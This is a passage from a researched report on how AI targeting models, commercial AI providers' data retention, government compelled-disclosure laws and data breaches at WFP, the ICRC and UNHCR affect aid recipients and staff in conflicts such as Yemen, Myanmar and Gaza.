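Labels can be missing for one side of a war, as in Yemen. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) grades hunger from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). Its snapshot for March to December 2026 covers only areas under the internationally recognised government, where IPC (2026) counted nearly 5 million people in phase 3 or worse. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Houthi Restrictions Hinder UN Efforts to Study Food Security in Yemen* reports that UN officials recommended hypothetical analyses for areas held by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital.

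Other sources still cover both sides. ACAPS's *Yemen Joint Monitoring Report* (2026) uses a risk model to estimate how many people live in areas at risk of phase 4 or worse. Its November 2025 estimate was 7.6 million people in Houthi areas and 6.4 million in government areas. So the Houthi areas, which are missing from the 2026 snapshot, may well have the greater need. A model trained on that snapshot alone would have no examples from them.

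In Myanmar the problem is the population count. The military government's 2024 census counted 32.2 million people and estimated another 19.1 million in areas census workers could not reach, partly from satellite images, according to Reuters' *Myanmar says 2024 census shows population of 51.3 million* (2025). The estimates make up 37% of the total, while the Burmese broadcaster DVB puts their share of the 2014 census at about 2%. An aid organisation that used the 2024 figures to divide food by population would rely on one party's estimates for areas its opponents hold. The 2014 census isn't a safe substitute. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, reported that that census missed about 1.09 million people in northern Rakhine State, where most of those who wanted to register as Rohingya were not counted.

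Missing records can also make conditions look better than they are. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) forecast whether districts in up to 80 countries would reach phase 3 within three, six or nine months. Once a conflict database covers a country, they enter a month with no recorded fighting as zero. This is sensible where reporters can work, but if an army cuts phone service and journalists leave, a violent month may look peaceful. Their main displacement figures exist only for whole countries, so the model cannot account for which side of a front line displaced people are on.

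The forecasts were nearly perfect in Yemen and South Sudan, where crises are so common that predicting one is usually right. In Nigeria, where they are rarer, the model scored only 0.43 out of 1 on the study's main measure, despite more than 11,000 test records. The model could not reliably forecast phase 4, the level at which mistakes cause the most deaths. Records of fighting contributed little to the predictions, although a separate analysis found that a sharp rise in fighting increased the chance of a crisis three months later by up to 4.9 percentage points. A model can therefore score well overall while giving little weight to a battle that has just begun.

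### Tests in conflict and displacement settings

There is little direct evidence from wars, and none of these studies compares exclusion errors on two sides of an active front line. The closest test of selecting recipients comes from Afghanistan. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) matched 535 households from 80 villages in Balkh province to phone records from 2015 and 2016. They then tested whether a model could identify the households that a government programme for the "ultra-poor" had chosen.

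The phone model identified 42% of the ultra-poor households, compared with 49% for an index of possessions and 45% for a measure of household spending, so it was almost as good as an expensive survey. But 28% of ultra-poor households had no phone, compared with 12% of the others. The phone method remained nearly as accurate as the surveys when households without phones were put first in the queue, but it was barely better than random selection when they were put last.

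The model's training labels came from past decisions about who received aid. A local charity, village leaders and a government team had villagers rank their neighbours by wealth, and interviewers then checked six criteria. One criterion, that the main woman in the household was under 50, does not measure hunger. A model trained on these choices learns to repeat them, including any favouritism in the village rankings. The programme also chose relatively accessible villages, so the results may not hold in more dangerous places. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for the study, which might have mattered more to a commander fighting American troops than the model's error rates.

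*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) used phone and satellite data from Sri Lanka in 2013, a few years after the civil war. The researchers trained a model with poverty labels from eight provinces, then used it to identify the poorest quarter of small districts in the ninth. The model found 94% of those districts when tested on Western Province but only 46% when tested on Northern Province, where much of the war took place. Random selection would have found 25%. The study does not establish that the war caused the difference, since livelihoods and phone coverage also vary between the provinces.

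Researchers from the UN refugee agency, the World Bank and Chalmers University found a similar problem with displaced people (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026, *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings*). They applied a satellite model trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries to areas with refugees and displaced people, where it explained almost none of the variation in living standards. After they retrained it on surveys from such areas, it explained 62% in South Sudan, 44% in Zambia and 28% in Cameroon, but it still tended to make the poorest places look better off than they were. Retraining requires local surveys, so it is hardest to do where an armed group blocks them.

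Models that map damage or displacement have an easier task, but they also miss cases. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) reports that a model using satellite radar found 84.6% of the damage in its test set. It missed some damaged buildings. In one case it detected the damage, but the final list omitted the building because it was not on the underlying map. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) cites a study that estimated displacement in Ukraine by detecting cars in satellite images. Counting cars gives little information about people who fled on foot or by train.

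### How people compare with models

The alternative, human selection, also makes large errors. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that governments in at least fifty countries use proxy means tests, and cites research on people misreporting their circumstances and colluding to qualify. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2004 review that found little difference in accuracy between these formulas and selection by the community. In a quarter of the programmes reviewed, the better-off received more than their share. Nowak cites a review of 42 schemes for the poor in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44% of the people they were meant to reach. The schemes had different rules and populations, so the review does not show that Togo's exclusion error of 53% was normal.

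People also tend to favour their own group. Nowak cites a meta-analysis that found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, though the data did not come from wars. In wartime, an armed group can also threaten the village leaders who draw up the list. It can't threaten a model in the same way, but it can shut down phone towers, refuse identity cards or keep interviewers out. Village favouritism may vary from place to place, so some of it may cancel out across a province, whereas a missing phone network pushes the errors in one direction for everyone who depended on it.

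Haas argues that humans are not inherently better at identifying need and that organisations should judge a model against the realistic alternatives. In Togo that comparison favoured the model. A model would compare less well behind a front line with no phone service, where even a hurried list from local nurses would include people missing from the model's data. Models can also complement other methods. In Afghanistan, methods based on phone records, possessions and spending produced largely different errors, and combining all three kinds of data was more accurate than using any one alone.

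### Quotas, field checks and appeals

To measure the gap, an organisation needs to sample people in need on both sides without relying on phones, usually by sending interviewers door to door. Spencer (2021) reports in *Humanitarian AI* that nothing at the time required aid organisations to audit their AI systems for bias.

A quota reserves a share of the aid for each side. In the invented province, the model selected 9,000 needy people, so equal quotas would be 4,500 each. But only 4,000 needy people in the east are visible, so even a perfect model would leave 500 eastern places empty or give them to people who are not in need. The exclusion errors would be 55% in the west and 60% in the east, a gap of only 5 points, but the programme would reach 500 fewer needy people in total. Setting quotas also requires knowing the level of need on each side, and in a country like Myanmar the warring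 parties may dispute even the number of residents.

Giving priority to households without phones worked in the Afghan data because they were more often ultra-poor. It would work badly in a town where shelling has cut off phone service to rich and poor alike. It also gives people a reason to hide their phones.

Field checks on people already selected can remove those who don't need aid, but cannot find anyone the model missed. Suppose outreach workers in the east registered 4,000 of the 6,000 needy people who were missing from the phone data, and the selection worked equally well for them. It would pick another 3,000 people, and the gap would close. This would require enough aid for them and permission to move around the east.

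Appeals can widen the gap. If people can appeal only by phone, and every appeal from a needy person succeeds, the programme still misses 2,000 people in the west and 6,000 in the east. The gap grows from 30 points to 40 because most of the people missed in the east have no working phone. An appeals desk in a clinic or market on each side would avoid this. Algama and colleagues recommend appeals, outreach to areas with weak coverage, and a rule that a low score alone never excludes a household, but they have not tested these measures.

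Nowak proposes a similar rule for software that ranks households. The software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. So far Nowak has trained the system only on simulated people. A reviewer can correct a bad ranking, but only for people in the queue. When there is aid for about a third of those in need, a place near the end of the queue may amount to rejection.

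## What an AI provider receives and which governments can demand it

An aid organisation can run a selection model on its own computers, but most everyday AI tools send an outside company whatever staff type. Suppose a field worker has written a report on the shelling of a village and wants a 200-word summary for a donor. The report names two witnesses, gives a local commander's phone number and identifies the clinic that took in the wounded. She pastes it into a commercial chatbot and attaches a photo of the damage.

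### The path of one query

| What the AI provider receives | In this case | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full report | Who saw the shelling, and which commander the organisation talks to |
| Attachment | The photo, perhaps with coordinates stored in the file | Where a witness lives |
| Account details | Her name, email address and employer | Which organisation holds the information |
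| Metadata | Time, device and internet address | Roughly where she works, and when |

Encryption hides the report while it crosses the internet, and the provider's computers decrypt it on arrival. The provider's software adds its own instructions, the model writes the summary, and separate programs called classifiers check the exchange for misuse. A copy may then go into the provider's logs. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs, which publishes guidance on AI for life-science companies, OpenAI's logs hold prompts, answers and metadata for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm.

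A person may also read the report. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read one in some cases, such as when a classifier flags it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A classifier might well flag a report that describes explosives, militias and abuse, though there are no public figures on how often this happens to aid workers.

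The choice of seller affects which company holds the organisation's data, though workers can't tell the difference from the answers they see. If the organisation uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service, any stored prompts stay with Amazon, but if it uses them through Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic processes the data. OpenAI also passes content to its own service providers and encrypts it in transit.

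### Free, business and zero-retention terms

How long Anthropic keeps the worker's report depends on how she sends it. The periods below come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and, for personal accounts as of October 2025, *How long do you store my data*. An API connects the organisation's own software directly to the model.

| How she sends the report | How long Anthropic may keep it |
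|---|---|
| Personal account, with training allowed | Up to 5 years |
| Chat window on a business plan | As long as her employer's settings allow |
| API on standard business terms | Usually up to 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | No stored copy after the answer |
| API, as a stored file | Until someone deletes it or it expires |
| Business account or API, if a classifier flags the exchange | Up to 2 years, even with zero retention |

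Training on data is separate from storing it. OpenAI does not train on business data by default, and Anthropic does so only with the customer's express permission. On a personal account, the worker chooses whether to allow training, and her choice also applies to the two witnesses' information.

Zero retention leaves out some products and some records. At Anthropic, the standard arrangement applies mainly to the API and excludes the chat windows of its business plans, where an aid worker would probably paste a report. Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' results, so a record that something looked suspicious can remain after the text is gone. OpenAI customers who get prior approval and accept extra requirements can choose zero retention or a lighter option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all customer content out of the monitoring logs.

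The terms also change quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data storage for its strongest models, even for customers with zero retention. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question. Businesses objected, and by September Anthropic was withdrawing the requirement, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system for running safety checks without storing prompts.

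Under Anthropic's replacement, eligible customers can keep the safety records in their own cloud storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers must opt in separately to the storage, to control of the encryption keys and to fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing, but customers pay their cloud host for the storage. A large agency with its own engineers could set this up, but a local charity with one part-time technician probably could not. The charity would still have to notice each time the terms changed.

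### Staff use outside official systems

In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's January 2026 survey, 45% of respondents said their organisation had no AI policy, and nearly a third said it had not adopted AI. Yet almost all respondents had used AI for work, so many of them must use tools that their employer did not choose. The Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025) calls this "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by employees without formal approval or oversight. The survey does not show how many paste in sensitive material, and some uses, such as correcting the grammar of a job advert, create little risk.

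When the field worker uses a personal account, the contract is between her and the provider, so her employer cannot shorten the storage period, delete the report after she leaves or find out which reports she has sent. If a government demands the account's contents, the provider has no obvious reason to contact the employer.

If AI tools are banned, an aid worker may use one on her own phone instead, especially if a donor wants the summary tonight. An approved tool on business terms gives her an alternative. She can also remove names before entering the text, but a description such as "the only midwife in the village" still identifies a witness.

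Vendors' updates can also introduce AI, so Coppi advises aid organisations to assume that any external digital system may contain it, particularly if they cannot inspect the system. Coppi also warns that most organisations can get such services only through free licences. Those with the least money would then depend on terms they cannot negotiate.

### What metadata gives away

Removing every name from a prompt does not remove the metadata, which can show when and where an account connected. Suppose three accounts normally connect from an organisation's office in one town. One Tuesday they disconnect at nine in the morning and reconnect at three in the afternoon from a town across the front line. Anyone with the logs can infer that staff crossed the line, who they were and roughly how long it took. If this happens every second Tuesday, that person can also guess the date of the next crossing.

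Governments can sometimes obtain such records more easily than content. In US terrorism and espionage investigations, senior FBI officials can use a National Security Letter to demand subscriber details and transaction records, but not the content of messages.

Providers can hand over only what they hold. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes a subpoena that the messaging service Signal received in a criminal case. Signal supplied the dates the account was created and last connected, because it had nothing else. By contrast, a US intelligence court can order Apple to disclose connection records and the photos, email and device backups in its cloud. An AI provider on standard business terms is closer to Apple's position than to Signal's, at least for the about 30 days it keeps prompts.

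### Laws that compel a vendor to disclose data

Compelled disclosure is a government's legal power to make a company hand over a customer's data. An aid organisation that receives a government demand can refuse, go to court or claim immunity, but if the demand goes to its vendor, the organisation depends on the vendor to object. Raab-Gray's *Cloud and Government Access*, a chapter in Massimo Marelli's edited handbook on data protection for aid organisations, sets out the main American and European laws.

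| Power | What authorities can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Content and traffic data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls | Certain criminal proceedings |
| US FISA Section 702 | Communications of selected foreigners outside the US | Foreign intelligence purpose |
| UK Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act | Stored data from providers abroad | A judge's order and an agreement with the other country |
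| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Content and related data, which agencies may intercept in bulk | National security, among other grounds |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Certain data from a provider in another member state | Criminal investigations |

These laws generally contain no exemption for humanitarian data. The British law on overseas orders comes closest, because it excludes confidential records about help a voluntary organisation gives for a person's welfare. Raab-Gray thinks this might cover some aid records, but very rarely. The EU regulation has applied in full since August 2026. EU judges have ruled out laws that make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data, but they allow access in specific terrorism cases, which could include access to records of an aid organisation's calls with an armed group.

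China's government also has broad powers to demand data. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Switching from an American to a Chinese provider therefore changes which government can demand an organisation's data, and may cause trouble with any armed group that regards Beijing as hostile.

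### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the intelligence power most relevant to aid workers who are not American. US agencies choose foreign people or groups outside the country, identify the phone numbers or email addresses they use, and require American companies to supply the communications. A special court approves the general procedures once a year but does not rule on each target. Section 702 had about 349,823 targets in 2025. Only about 606 people or groups were targets under the FISA powers that require a court to find probable cause, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

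The agencies can target a person who is not suspected of anything if they reasonably expect that person to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence, on topics that include foreign governments and counterterrorism. An aid worker who negotiates with an armed group could fit that description. But the agencies collect from accounts that a target uses, so they would have to select the worker's own account to get her prompt. The commander's number in her report would not by itself expose it. They are not allowed to target American citizens or companies incorporated in the US, which protects an American charity more than its Kenyan staff or a Swiss partner.

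In 2024 Congress widened the law's definition of a communications provider to include any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions such as restaurants and homes. An AI provider that stores its users' messages probably meets that definition. It is less clear whether a prompt to a model, which no other person receives, counts as a communication.

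Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that these orders stay in force until they expire. Companies must still comply with them, though they can challenge them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The court reportedly approved the programme for a year in March 2026, so the existing authority should expire on 17 March 2027.

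Congress may restore the law before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the law to the annual defence bill, and the question was still open in mid-November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement for searches for Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a Sudanese nurse whose messages an agency had collected.

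If Congress does not act, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect more aid workers, since a person who negotiates with an armed group does not normally work for it.

### Why the server's location does not settle the matter

Vendors often offer to store or process data in a chosen region, and Anthropic's API has a setting for this. But the CLOUD Act applies to data in the "possession, custody or control" of a provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the servers are. The Act does not define those words. A company that can open logs stored in Frankfurt from California would seem to control them.

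Raab-Gray gives the example of an aid organisation that stores notes of its talks with the leader of a listed terrorist group with a New York cloud company whose servers are in Europe. American authorities could demand the notes to prosecute the leader, and could forbid the company from telling the organisation. British investigators could also demand them under an agreement between the UK and the US. The same agreement lets American authorities demand data from British companies, so using a British cloud company would not put the notes out of their reach. The US has a similar agreement with Australia.

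Server location still has some effect, because the police and courts of each host country may be able to demand the data. Some countries also forbid companies to help foreign authorities. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorisation, which may stop a Swiss provider from helping foreign authorities reach data stored there. The protection is weaker if the provider uses an American subcontractor that can read the same data. An organisation therefore has to check who owns and operates each service that handles its data, as well as where the servers are.

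### Immunities of the UN, the ICRC and other organisations

UN agencies have the strongest legal protection. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives inviolable "wherever located". According to Raab-Gray, archives in modern practice include data and infrastructure that the UN owns, holds or uses. A government bound by the convention may not seize them, and UN agencies can refuse to answer to its courts.

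The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions give it wartime tasks, and many states have granted it immunities. The US did so by executive order in 1988. Such a grant binds only the state that made it, unless the immunity has become part of customary international law. The strength of the ICRC's defence against an order for data could therefore vary from country to country.

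Most non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no such immunity, because they are private bodies registered under national law. States reserve immunities mainly for organisations they set up or entrust with an international task. An ordinary aid charity has to answer a valid court order much as a company does, though it can contest the order.

Immunity restricts the government, but the vendor does not hold it. A vendor usually has to comply with an order unless the vendor or someone else challenges it. Raab-Gray warns that the aid organisation might have no standing to claim immunity in a dispute between a government and a vendor. If the order is secret, the organisation will not know there is anything to contest. The vendor may also not know that an account holds UN data, especially if a staff member opened it with a private email address.

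Raab-Gray recommends a contract clause that requires the vendor to tell the authorities that the data may be immune. This could work even under a secrecy order, because the vendor would be informing the government, not the customer. An organisation can also use only providers and subcontractors in countries that recognise its immunity. Under that rule, an organisation without immunity in the US could not use many of the strongest AI models.

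### Known use against aid organisations

These laws set out what governments may do, but no government is publicly known to have used them to obtain an aid organisation's AI prompts. Raab-Gray illustrates the laws with invented organisations. Because the orders are secret, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that prompts are safe. ODNI publishes the number of targets but not their identities, so nobody outside government can tell whether any worked for aid organisations.

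There is better evidence that intelligence agencies take an interest in such organisations. In December 2013 the Guardian reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American agencies had listed UNICEF and the medical charity Médecins du Monde among their surveillance targets. The documents concerned spying on communications and did not show that anyone had ordered a cloud company to disclose aid records. Armies and armed groups have also obtained data about aid recipients in ways that require no order to an AI provider, such as leaks and official data sharing.

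The risk also depends heavily on the material. Few governments would go to court for a training timetable, but prosecutors and intelligence agencies would both have an obvious use for notes of talks with a wanted commander. Raab-Gray discusses another sensitive case, the medical records of a sexual-violence survivor. A prosecutor might want them as evidence against the attacker, but disclosure would take the decision to report the crime away from the survivor and could lead the community to reject the survivor.

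### What encryption can and cannot protect

Encryption works well for files that an organisation only needs to store. If it encrypts a register of aid recipients on its own laptop before uploading it, and keeps the key, the cloud host holds only scrambled data. A government that orders the host to disclose the file gets the same scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt it. The organisation has to guard the key, because the host cannot restore the register without it.

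"Customer-managed" keys sound similar but often protect less. The customer can create, replace or withdraw the key, but the provider's systems use it to decrypt data whenever the service needs to read it. This helps against a thief who copies the disks, but less against a government that orders the provider to copy data while the key is active.

A language model needs readable text. Its software splits the prompt into short pieces, turns each into numbers and combines them with the model's trained parameters. If the field worker sent an encrypted report without the key, the model could not make sense of it. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are generally far too slow for large models. The provider must therefore have the readable text in memory, at least briefly, even if it stores nothing afterwards. Zero retention offers no protection against an order to copy messages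 as they pass through, and agencies have used Section 702 to collect data in transit as well as stored data.

Confidential computing limits a cloud host's access to a worker's report. The provider runs the model in a sealed area of the processor, and the chip encrypts that area's memory. Before sending the report, the worker's device requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the software running there, a check called attestation. If the statement matches an approved version, the device encrypts the report so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. The cloud host's staff then cannot read the report from memory, and the host has no readable copy to give a government.

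The worker still has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of protection. The software inside the sealed area may keep logs or send suspicious prompts to a reviewer, so somebody has to inspect it before approving it. Her account details and metadata remain outside the sealed area. A government could also order the provider to install a version that copies prompts. Attestation would reveal that the software had changed, but a small aid organisation would have trouble telling such a version from a routine update.

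## How data about aid recipients reach a party to the conflict

A government or armed group can find out who receives aid without going through an AI provider. It can break into the aid organisation's register, demand the data as a condition of access, or get them from an organisation that shares them willingly.

In *Scenario 25*, an invented case from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, an attacker takes an aid organisation's data and uses them to find people of one ethnic group, both civilians and fighters, in order to arrest or kill them. People stop regarding the organisation as neutral, it loses access, and its staff suffer security incidents. Such harm requires a party to the conflict to obtain the data, use them to find someone, and then act against that person. In the real cases from Gaza, Yemen and Bangladesh, nobody has publicly traced that whole sequence from an aid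 record to an arrest or a death.

### How AI links separate records

Massimo Marelli, who edited the data protection handbook, warns in *Hacking humanitarians* that attackers may collect as many large datasets as they can and link them to profile individuals, who could be aid recipients or people the organisation negotiates with. Suppose an army is looking for an enemy commander, knows his sister's name, and has obtained three datasets.

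| Dataset | What it contains | What the army learns |
|---|---|---|
| Aid register | Names, ID and phone numbers, relatives, neighbourhoods | Which phone is the sister's and where she lives now |
| Phone company's log | Phone numbers and the towers they used | Where she went on Friday |
| Checkpoint camera | Faces and times | Who travelled with her |

An ordinary database program can link the register to the phone log because both contain her number. When records have no number in common, AI can help by matching different Latin spellings of an Arabic name, or by comparing a face at the checkpoint with a photo in another register. Some registers already hold most of the details needed to link records. According to the *My Services Privacy Notice* of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), an online portal run by the agency can hold a person's selfie, identity documents, phone number, address, serious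 health problems and the internet address of their device.

Software that searches for a face also returns strangers who look similar. If N is the number of people in the register and f is the chance that the software wrongly matches any one of them, then:

Expected false matches = N × f

If a face search wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 faces (an invented rate), a search of 2 million faces returns 20 wrong people on average. If leaked locations let the army search only the 20,000 people in one neighbourhood, the average falls to 0.2. This makes the search useful to the army, but nearly one search in five would still return at least one wrong person, whom soldiers might arrest.

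### The WFP breach in Gaza

More than 2 million people in Gaza have registered for food and cash through an app run by WFP. On 14 May 2026 intruders gained access to the app and exposed the data of about 600,000 households, according to The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (2026). The data included names, ID numbers, mobile numbers and locations down to the neighbourhood.

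WFP has not said how many people this affects. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement by Access Now, other groups and academics, puts the likely number in the millions because the app requires the names and ID numbers of all household members. The app also asked for dates of birth, marital status, pregnancies, disabilities, the number of times a family had moved since October 2023 and the date of its latest move. It is unclear whether the intruders reached those fields. An army that already had a list of residents would gain mainly their current locations, because many families in Gaza have moved repeatedly since their older addresses were recorded.

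WFP told recipients about the breach in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. A whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy, the reporters who broke the story, that an independent expert had warned WFP about weaknesses in the app two days before the breach. According to the whistleblower, staff in Palestine passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the security team assured them that it had fixed the problem. The intrusion happened the same day, and WFP noticed it a day or two later. WFP has confirmed the date of the breach but said it could not answer questions about the rest of the whistleblower's account.

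Auditors had already found in 2017 that WFP needed major improvements in how it protected recipients' data. A 2022 audit of its Palestine operations had found that the office, because it lacked technical capacity, had neither assessed nor reduced the risks of collecting personal data. WFP said the breach did not affect its other data systems. Those include a Palantir-supported platform that combines data from several sources, so anyone who stole data from it would get records that were already partly linked.

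Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. WFP said it knew of no misuse, but according to the whistleblower it had still not done a risk assessment by 31 May, so its statement offers little reassurance. Access Now calls the exposed data "exactly the kind of information that fuels the targeting of civilians". This reasonably describes what an army could do with the data, but it is not evidence that Israel, Hamas or anyone else fighting in Gaza has them.

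### Breaches at the ICRC and UNHCR

The closest precedent is the cyberattack that the ICRC announced in January 2022. The stolen records came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). They concerned detainees, missing people and families separated by war, migration or disaster. In December 2026, UNHCR announced a breach of a health information system used in at least 11 countries, including South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Greig's *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach* (2026).

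| | ICRC | WFP in Gaza | UNHCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 9 November 2021 | 14 May 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Discovery | 18 January 2022 | A day or two later, according to the whistleblower | Not disclosed |
| Announcement | 19 January 2022 | 31 May 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Affected | More than 515,000 people | About 600,000 households | 660,000 people |
| Data | Names, locations, contact details | Names, ID and phone numbers, locations | Personal details, plus health data for 140,000 people |
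| Attacker | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The ICRC took 70 days to discover its intruders but announced the breach the next day. It also published a frank account of what had gone wrong. The attackers entered through a known flaw in a login program that the ICRC had not yet patched. They then disguised themselves as legitimate users, which gave them access to the data despite the encryption. Part of their code worked only on the servers they were attacking, so they had targeted the ICRC deliberately. They used the kind of tools that mainly well-resourced hacking groups use. This is consistent with a government's involvement but does not prove it, and the ICRC declined to speculate.

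The ICRC presumes that the attackers copied the data. A month after discovering the breach, it had no conclusive evidence that anyone had published or traded the data, and nobody had asked for a ransom. An intelligence service would have no reason to do any of these things, so their absence is little evidence that no warring party has the records. The breach did disrupt the ICRC's programme for reuniting families, which had been reconnecting an average of 12 missing people a day with their relatives. The ICRC had to shut down the programme's systems, but staff kept basic tracing going by other means.

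### Demands as a condition of access

A party to the conflict can also ask for data openly, and an aid organisation that refuses may lose access. In Yemen, both the party and the aid organisation could cite a legitimate concern in such a dispute.

In December 2018, WFP discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting food, according to Middle East Eye's *World Food Programme blames partial suspension of Yemen food aid on Houthis*. It also found that people were selling aid and that local officials were manipulating the selection of recipients and falsifying records, as Biometric Update's *Yemen rebels agree to biometric WFP aid distribution system* reports. WFP wanted to register recipients by their irises, fingerprints or faces, as it already did in areas under the internationally recognised government.

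*Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) reported in early June 2019 that the argument over who would control the biometric data threatened to disrupt aid. The Houthis said that WFP insisted on controlling the data, in breach of Yemeni law. Middle East Eye reports that the Houthi aid authority, which controlled the list of recipients, regarded the biometric system as a threat to national security.

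Whoever holds such a list has some power over the people on it. If the Houthis controlled it, they could choose who received food and look up where families lived. But leaving it with WFP meant the Houthis had to trust that the data would never reach the coalition bombing them. They had some reason to worry, since leaked documents had already listed another UN agency, UNICEF, as a target of British and American surveillance.

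WFP partially suspended food aid in June, affecting about 850,000 people in the capital, Sana'a. It had told its board in advance that if the authorities rejected biometrics, it would consider a wider suspension of general food aid but continue its nutrition programmes. The two sides signed a deal on 3 August, and WFP said it had written guarantees from the Houthis, according to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019). Debriefer's *WFP to resume food aid in Yemen's Sana'a* (2019) reports that the deal provided for the biometric registration of 9 million people. WFP said the agreement would protect recipients' privacy and allow it to bring in the staff and equipment for registration.

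There is no public evidence that either army obtained biometric data through this dispute. The documented harm came from the suspension, and the people who lost their rations had no say in the negotiations. An organisation facing a demand for data therefore has to weigh the harm of losing access against the risk of misuse.

Israel recently began requiring aid organisations that want access to the West Bank and Gaza to hand over personal information about their staff, rather than about aid recipients. Israel's Supreme Court upheld the requirement on 20 May 2026, six days after the WFP breach, and gave organisations 30 days to comply or end their operations there, Goldberg and Loy report. Organisations must either give one party to the conflict a list of their employees, who may then be afraid to work, or leave their patients without care. A Gazan aid worker told the reporters that such data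 could be used to track people down, a fear the breach had made worse.

### Rohingya data sent to Myanmar

In the best-documented case of aid recipients' data reaching the authorities they had fled, data about Rohingya refugees went to Myanmar through Bangladesh. More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, have crossed into Bangladesh since 2016 after expulsions and mass atrocities. In 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering them. The refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services.

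According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh then sent Myanmar lists of at least 830,000 names, with thumbprint images and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar reportedly agreed to take back about 42,000 of these people, or 5%. UNHCR said that it had no part in drawing up the lists but confirmed that, from 2019 onwards, their data came from the joint registration.

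The dispute is about consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that when they registered they believed the data were only for the card, services and a headcount. The other said a UNHCR officer had asked for his consent, but that he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. One man found that his receipt had "yes" ticked beside data-sharing with Myanmar, and said nobody had asked him. The receipts were in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

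UNHCR gave a very different account in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). It said that staff had asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice before taking a signature, and explained that refusing would not affect aid. It also said that those who refused still got the same services. UNHCR argued that the lists protected the refugees' right to return, because most had no documents to prove where they came from.

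The interviews don't show how often staff failed to ask. Human Rights Watch spoke to only 24 people, and they were unrepresentative because 21 of them were on the list of people Myanmar had cleared for return. But UNHCR has not published the number who refused, which would help to test its account. It conceded that fuller explanations might have helped in some cases, and that it had done several smaller risk assessments instead of the full one its policy requires. In November 2018 a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", though UNHCR later said that Reuters had left out the context.

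All 21 refugees on the list of people cleared for return went into hiding in other camps because they feared that Bangladesh would force them back. Twelve of them were on lists from 2019, which therefore drew on UNHCR's data. By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, and UNHCR's monitoring had found no harm. That finding seems to leave out the fear that made people abandon their homes. One man had also learned that his name was on a Myanmar list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group, and thought his clearance might be a trap. There is no evidence that his registration put him on the Myanmar list.

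### Notification systems and military AI

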